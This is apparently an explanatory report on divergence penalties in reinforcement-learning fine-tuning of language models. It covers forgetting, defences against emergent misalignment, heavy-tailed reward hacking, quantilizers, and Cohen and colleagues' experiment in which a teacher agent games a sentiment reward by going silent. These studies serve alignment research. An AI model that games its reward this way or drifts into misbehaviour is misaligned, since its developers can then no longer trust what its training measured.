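The evidence on the penalty itself is mixed. It made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, where there was little forgetting to prevent. In CARE-RFT, it preserved factual accuracy during maths training, but in the SQL experiment it did worse than no penalty. A penalty on the training prompts can help preserve other skills, but a developer has to test those skills to know whether it did.

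### Keeping some of the old prompts

Developers who still have prompts from the old task can calculate a penalty on those instead. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to do this and proposes one called Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL).

The method starts by splitting forward KL into three parts. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability q, the divergence is

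change in accuracy + q × change in the mix of correct answers + (1 − q) × change in the mix of wrong answers.

Each "change" here is a forward KL divergence. CoKL penalises only the change in the mix of correct answers, so a policy can become more accurate, or give different wrong answers, without increasing the penalty. If rewards and penalties apply to the same prompts, the best policy under CoKL is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. The best policy under ordinary KL is still sometimes wrong. With β = 0.1 and a reference that is right 40% of the time, the best policy under ordinary KL is right 94% of the time with forward KL and 99.99% with reverse KL.

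That advantage matters less when the penalty applies to old prompts that no longer earn a reward. Ordinary KL is then smallest when the policy answers those prompts exactly as the reference did, which is the goal when preserving a skill. But CoKL would not penalize a fall in accuracy from 80% to 1%, as long as the remaining correct answers kept the same proportions relative to each other.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps and then on general chat for 600 or 800. The reference was the model after maths training. They calculated each penalty on prompts from a store of 512 old maths problems, not on the chat prompts. Each cell below gives the average score on three maths tests, followed by the chat score from a reward model.

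| Method during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Rehearsal of correct reference answers | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

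Without a penalty, the smallest model lost 91% of its maths score and the largest lost 20%, which is further evidence that on-policy training can cause a lot of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in supervised training on chemistry, where models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had the same trade-off.

Forward KL on stored prompts recovered much of the lost performance at every model size. Reverse KL recovered less in the two smaller models, and the largest, at 4B, scored lower on maths with it than with no penalty. The researchers tuned both penalties only on the 1.7B model, so the poor 4B result may be partly due to an unsuitable β.

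CoKL scored within 0.6 points of forward KL on maths at every model size, and 1.2 to 6.9 points higher on chat. Simple rehearsal preserved maths as well as CoKL did, and without CoKL's stored reference answers, the 1.7B model lost nearly all the protection. As in the experiments on variety, much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model its old correct answers.

Those answers may also explain why CoKL's theoretical weakness did little harm. If none of the eight new attempts at an old problem is correct, the code can't calculate CoKL's second term, so it trains only on the reference's correct answers, which directly raises the probability of a correct answer. This happened in 3% to 16% of groups, depending on model size. Adding an explicit penalty for falling accuracy gave no consistent improvement in mathematics and lowered the chat scores.

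The stored prompts add computation. For the 0.6B model, the first training step took 205 seconds without a penalty and between 293 and 323 seconds in the other runs.

### Pretraining text as an anchor

A developer who wants to preserve general abilities may have no list of old tasks from which to store prompts. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used a broader kind of rehearsal. During reinforcement learning, its researchers mixed in a small fraction of the text used to train GPT-3, the original model. In effect, they maximised

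penalised reward + γ × average log-probability of the pretraining text,

where γ sets the strength of the second term. This reduced the losses on academic benchmarks, and in several cases the scores exceeded GPT-3's. Human ratings and safety stayed roughly the same. The researchers found it more effective than simply increasing the KL coefficient.

The choice of prompts helps explain the difference. A larger KL coefficient restricts change on the reinforcement learning prompts, including the changes the reward is meant to produce. Pretraining text covers many other contexts, so training on it can counter skill losses there while leaving the model freer to change on the rewarded prompts.

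This kind of rehearsal ties the model to a body of text rather than to the starting model's behaviour. The gradient pushes the policy to imitate web pages even before the policy has changed. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a model has usually learned to follow instructions, which web pages rarely demonstrate. A KL penalty on the same text would have zero gradient at the start and would resist only later changes. Averaging weights also sometimes worked better than rehearsal in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

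### General prompts and narrow fine-tuning

The same question applies to preserving good behaviour in general. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Because the training prompts cover only the narrow task, penalising divergence on them would mostly make the task harder to learn. Researchers have therefore tried applying the penalty to separate prompts that represent the behaviour they want to keep.

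*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways of using limited examples of good behaviour to prevent emergent misalignment and similar side effects. Mixing these examples into the training data wasn't enough to prevent them. A simple KL penalty on the same examples worked better than more sophisticated methods, though every method had some trade-off between learning the task and preserving good behaviour.

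In one test, researchers trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors, using data that also made it sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. The data for preserving good behaviour showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. The test is hard because examples about geography have to keep the model honest about mathematics.

The source of the rehearsed answers may explain why the KL penalty beat mixing here, while rehearsal matched forward KL in the CoKL experiments. There, the reference model had written the correct answers itself, so imitating them kept the policy close to the reference. The examples of good behaviour in *Selective Generalization* came from another source. Training on them teaches the model that dataset's patterns, while a KL penalty on the same examples preserves the starting model's full set of next-token probabilities.

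These runs used supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers come from a fixed dataset. On-policy reinforcement learning might need less protection, or a different β. The penalty also applies only to the prompts that developers choose, so they need to test its effect on other kinds of question.

A penalty could also appear to work simply by stopping the model from learning anything. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) checks for this. It fine-tunes models on four narrow harmful datasets (code, law, medicine and security) and measures both their general misbehaviour and how well they learned the narrow task. It then applies the same defences to harmless training tasks. A useful defence should prevent the general misbehaviour and still let the model learn the harmless tasks.

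The timing of a penalty may matter as well as the prompts it is computed on. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a KL penalty that weakens during fine-tuning, as a way to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits from its training data. If such traits take hold early, a temporary penalty might block them and still let the model learn the task later. But once the penalty has faded, it no longer limits how further training changes the model.

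## What happens when the reward or the starting model is wrong?

Developers often keep a fine-tuned model near its starting model because they don't trust the reward. They expect a model that stays close to one whose behavior they know to do limited harm, even if the reward is sometimes wrong. This works only if harmful changes raise the divergence penalty by more than they raise the reward, and if the starting model behaves well in the situations the fine-tuned model reaches.

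### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail completely even when the policy stays very close to the reference model. They treat the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. The result depends on how often the reference model's answers get extreme rewards. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t rises, the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, even a slow one such as e^(−t/100). Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution isn't.

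The proof constructs a policy in three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down every other answer to make room.

The boosted answers have total probability c/t and reward at least t, so they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. If their old probability was p, the reverse KL is about (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/p]. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the average reward can be arbitrarily high even when the KL is arbitrarily small.

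Suppose that the reference's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Its average reward is then 1.5.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | Average measured reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1,501.5 | 0.00005 |

The last policy gets 1,000 times the reference's measured reward but behaves differently in only one answer in a million. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value of its answers hardly changes. No choice of β prevents this, and the exponential optimum doesn't exist here because its normalising constant, the reference's average of exp(R/β), is infinite.

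Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and their rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if its largest values are extreme enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed β to increase both the reward and the KL. They worry more about runs that hold the KL at a target, where a policy could raise its measured reward by making its rare hacks more extreme while the quality of its other answers falls.

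### When errors have light tails

If the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a reverse KL of D from the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2D). That is 0.55 standard deviations at 0.15 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any light-tailed reward, the possible gain approaches zero as the KL does.

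They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty keeps improving the policy. When errors and values are normally distributed, this follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(value/β) × exp(error/β). Because error and value are independent, the second factor doesn't affect which values the policy favours, so true value rises just as it would with a perfect reward.

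Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero at every level of quality aren't enough. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers within one standard deviation of average get errors, all of them large. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. True value levels off within one standard deviation of where it started, however high a score the developers select for.

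### What the tails look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in two of the three tests, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL of 13 nats. The theorem requires the opposite, a large gain at a small KL, although a stronger search might find sequences that raise the reward with less KL.

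These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, but light-tailed rewards don't prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true quality fell as a policy moved away from its starting model. They suspect that answers with the largest errors tend to be bad, which would break the independence assumption.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO and a small reward model, then scored the results with a stronger reward model. To make the tails heavier, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, so the ranking of answers stayed the same. With a KL penalty, the reward from the small reward model generally kept rising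 as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which respond more strongly to large probability ratios, the stronger reward model's score rose and levelled off.

The comparison showed the same pattern when repeated with an attack that feeds a reward model raw token numbers, which can earn high rewards for nonsense. However, every run used β = 1, and near the starting model a Rényi penalty of order 2 is twice as strong as KL and one of order 10 is ten times as strong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its type. The collapse also came after the policy had moved some distance from the starting model, so the experiment is better evidence of ordinary reward hacking made worse by heavy tails than of hacking at almost zero KL.

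A bounded reward rules out the construction. If every reward is between 0 and 1, changing 1% of answers raises the average by at most 0.01. The answer checkers used in mathematics training give bounded rewards. But Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward can misstate the goal. For example, a share-trading agent whose rewards are capped has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

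### Penalising large ratios

Even light tails don't help under a mixture penalty, because the penalty has a maximum that a large enough reward can exceed. In the first row of the table above, skew reverse KL with w = 0.8 is 0.0002 nats, about 650 times smaller than reverse KL.

The chi-squared divergence averages (r − 1)² over the reference's answers, where r = π/π0, so it grows with the square of r. It rises from about 100,000 in the first row of the table to 10¹⁵ in the last, where reverse KL is almost zero.

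This gives a limit on how much any quantity can change. Let f be the error, or the harm done by an answer. The change in its average is the reference's average of (r − 1) × (f − mean of f), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

change in the average of f ≤ √(chi-squared) × standard deviation of f under the reference.

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so raising the average reward by 15 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whatever the threshold. This minimum disappears if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite. For example, if rewards exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence toward zero as well.

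Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend chi-squared divergence because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Developers can check the reward model's mean squared error only on answers like those in its training data, which come from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the square root of that mean squared error.

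The optimum also differs from that of KL. Huang and colleagues define the penalty as half the divergence above, so the condition at the maximum is R(y) − βr(y) − λ = 0, and r rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Since r averages 1 under the reference, it cannot exceed 1 + (range of rewards)/β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible increase is 11-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold under reverse KL.

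The same straight line reaches zero, so the optimum gives zero probability to every answer whose reward falls below λ. In the earlier 50–50 example with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 eliminates the unrewarded behaviour. The chi-squared penalty strongly limits new behaviour but does not guarantee a minimum probability for old behaviour. Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty, which keeps every answer's probability above zero, but the guaranteed share is still only about exp(−range/β), as under KL alone.

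Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee a real improvement. They assume that measured and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference. Measured in standard deviations, any gain in measured reward is then ρ times the gain in true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times the change in an unrelated part. The unrelated part can change by at most √(chi-squared), so

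true gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)] / ρ.

If the measured and true rewards have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 and the fine-tuned model's chi-squared divergence from the starting model is 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

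Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as the actions they take. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, and in all four, penalising changes in the situations reached gave better true reward than the usual penalty on actions. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the penalty's strength and often did better. The guarantee still depends on knowing ρ, which developers can estimate only if they have some measure of the true reward.

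### Capping the ratio

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a hard limit on the ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with a system that pursues stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the reference's actions by measured reward, keeps the top share q and samples from them in their original proportions. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1%.

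No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(y) ≥ 0 is the harm done by action y, then

Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ Σ [π0(y)/q] h(y) = (1/q) × the reference's average harm.

The proof needs no assumption about the reward. In the heavy-tailed example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average measured reward of 7.0, and no extreme error can raise that to 1,500. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a similar cap. The chance that an answer is among the n draws is at most n times its probability under the reference, so average harm is at most n times the reference's.

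Limiting harm doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also studied policies that keep only answers above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the reward errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, average true value falls back to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because stricter selection only picks out answers with larger errors.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows how the guarantee can mislead when the reward misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose that half of the reference's actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and half do 100 units of unmeasured harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful half has the higher measured reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always does harm. Average harm, not counting benefits, doubles from 50 to 100 units, as the bound allows, but the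 quantilizer no longer takes the beneficial actions that offset the harm.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise that reward in all three. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

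The cap has to apply to whole answers or plans. If a program quantilizes each token with q = 0.5, an answer of 20 tokens can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the starting model.

An arithmetic mixture does not cap the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's. Its average harm is w times the trained policy's plus (1 − w) times the reference's. If no answer does more than B units of harm, the mixture adds at most wB to the reference's average harm. If harm has no limit, the mixture's average harm can be arbitrarily large. The next table shows the highest probability that each constraint permits for a harmful answer that the reference gives once in a million times.

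| Constraint | Highest probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 0.03% |
| Reverse KL at most 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Forward KL at most 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Arithmetic mixture, w = 0.1 | 10% |
| JS at most 0.1 | 26% |
| Skew reverse KL (w = 0.8) at most 0.1 | 90% |

A value of 0.1 isn't equally strict in every row, so a developer could tighten the weaker limits. The order still reflects how each measure treats rare answers. If the answer had been a thousand times rarer, the quantilizer's limit would fall a thousandfold, chi-squared's about 32-fold and reverse KL's by only about 43%. The other four would hardly change.

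A better reward model can reduce the need to keep the fine-tuned model near its starting model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it.

### A reference that can't rule anything out

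All these bounds multiply or add to what the reference does, so they are only as good as the reference. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference that predicts what trusted people would do. Their argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives them a meaningful probability.
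2. A reward-seeking policy can make those actions its normal behaviour, at a KL that depends on the predictor's probability and not on the people's.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, because "do whatever maximises this score" is a short instruction.
4. A good predictor favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

If all four hold, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a small KL from the predictor, even if no trusted person would behave that way. The predictor may still be very accurate on the trusted people's behaviour. If these people never take some action and the predictor gives it a 1% chance, the KL from the people to the predictor is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the predictor then has zero KL from the predictor but infinite KL from the people.

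Cohen and colleagues prove the result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. For any hypothesis about the people, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 30 more bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the first one's weight. Both fit the data equally well until the event happens, so their relative weight stays the same. Switching to the reward-maximising policy after the event therefore adds at most about 30 × ln 2, or 21 nats, to the divergence over the agent's whole remaining life.

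More training data helps very little. It makes new events harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### Twenty nats of silence

They looked for the same effect in a real model. An agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and the Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. The base model was also the reference, and the network's design limited the agent's KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

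With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL came at the start, when the agent departed from normal conversation. After a few silent turns, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget moving towards the same pattern but couldn't make every reply empty.

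GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better teacher.

| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

With the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. A low average KL per token can therefore hide one early switch that changes everything after it, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

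Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e⁻¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the base model made this behaviour too likely. But they couldn't calculate the KL divergence from real human conversation, so the experiment can't show that a perfect reference would have stopped the agent. The reward was also badly chosen, and some of the damage would probably have occurred with any reference. Silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward, so the experiment also doesn't test the premise that reward-maximising policies are simple, as they acknowledge.

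### An imitator that asks for help

Their alternative changes the reference and keeps the KL limit. The new imitator keeps every plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible hypotheses give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, its probability is 0. The action probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder.

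If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, which holds with high probability under suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. The log-ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio to the people, so

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖people).

Any limit on the first is also a limit on the second. Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite. No one can run the exact method because of the computation it requires, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiment with an approximation. They mention using several models in place of the full set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

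They also considered limiting total variation instead of KL, and found it worse. Even with a perfect reference, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely under such a limit, which is the behaviour they want to prevent.

A sceptic might reply that the theorem concerns a predictor no one can build, and that it proves a dangerous policy exists without showing that training would find it. A near-maximum reward is probably bad if an agent can tamper with its own reward, but for a model answering mathematics problems it may just mean that the answers are right. Many recent training recipes also have no KL penalty, so they don't rely on the protection that Cohen and colleagues question.

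Another objection is that a rule against doing anything a person might not do also excludes useful things that no person could do. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps towards it look strange, so their judgements of outcomes may be able to guide a system further than examples of their behaviour can. But rewards also become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and it isn't obvious whether they fail sooner than examples do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that their method aims for performance that is decently above human level and not catastrophic, and that it may give up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

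### A reference that is too sure of itself

The opposite fault is overconfidence. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations. In each situation, the network predicted a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ0 and variance σ0². The variance collapsed towards zero in situations the experts never reached, where the network should have been less certain.

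If the trained policy has mean μ and the same variance, the reverse KL is (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²). The gradient of the reference's log-probability with respect to an action a has size |a − μ0|/σ0². For a difference of 0.5, these come to:

| Reference's variance | Reverse KL (nats) | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 500 |

The KL and its gradients go to infinity as the reference's variance goes to zero. Rudner and colleagues tested this with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, reducing only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL and the gradients exploded, and training became slower, less stable or unsuccessful. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

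Setting a minimum variance prevents infinite values but doesn't fix the underlying problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to open a door. Several references shared the same average action, which succeeded about 80% of the time, but differed in how their uncertainty was estimated. With standard neural-network estimates, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, even though a floor kept every variance at about 0.01 or more. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, success reached nearly 100%, because the penalty was strong near the demonstrations and weak where the reference had no data.

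With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process increased the time per epoch on one task from 12 seconds to 47. It is also hard to apply to language models, which have huge vocabularies and training sets. The problem it addresses may well occur in language models too, since a softmax can put almost all its probability on a wrong token. Vassoyan and colleagues' method, which weakens the penalty where the starting model's predictions are uncertain, would then help only if those predictions are uncertain where they are likely to be wrong.

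### Would a mixture remove the explosion?

Comparing the policy with a mixture would remove most of it. With w = 0.8, skew reverse KL can't exceed 0.223 nats, however small the reference's variance. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture multiplies the reference's exploding gradient by the reference's share of the mixture at that action:

(1 − w)π0(a) / [wπ(a) + (1 − w)π0(a)].

In the first row of the table, this share is about one in a million at the policy's average action, so the gradient falls from 50 to 0.00005. Actions very close to the reference's choice can still have large gradients, but the policy rarely samples them once it has moved away.

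In this calculation, the mixture leaves the reference's mistaken prediction unchanged but stops holding the policy to it once the policy is far enough away. The policy can then learn the right action if the reward is reliable, or a harmful one if it isn't. A Gaussian process, by contrast, weakens the penalty only where the reference lacks data.

A mixture penalty would worsen the faults that Cohen and colleagues describe. Their agent had to use most of its KL budget to switch to silence. With a skewed penalty on each token, even the most surprising token in that switch would add at most 0.223 nats. Sampling from an arithmetic mixture also avoids exploding gradients, since it needs no penalty, but it guarantees every token at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the reference model, even when the token is a mistake.
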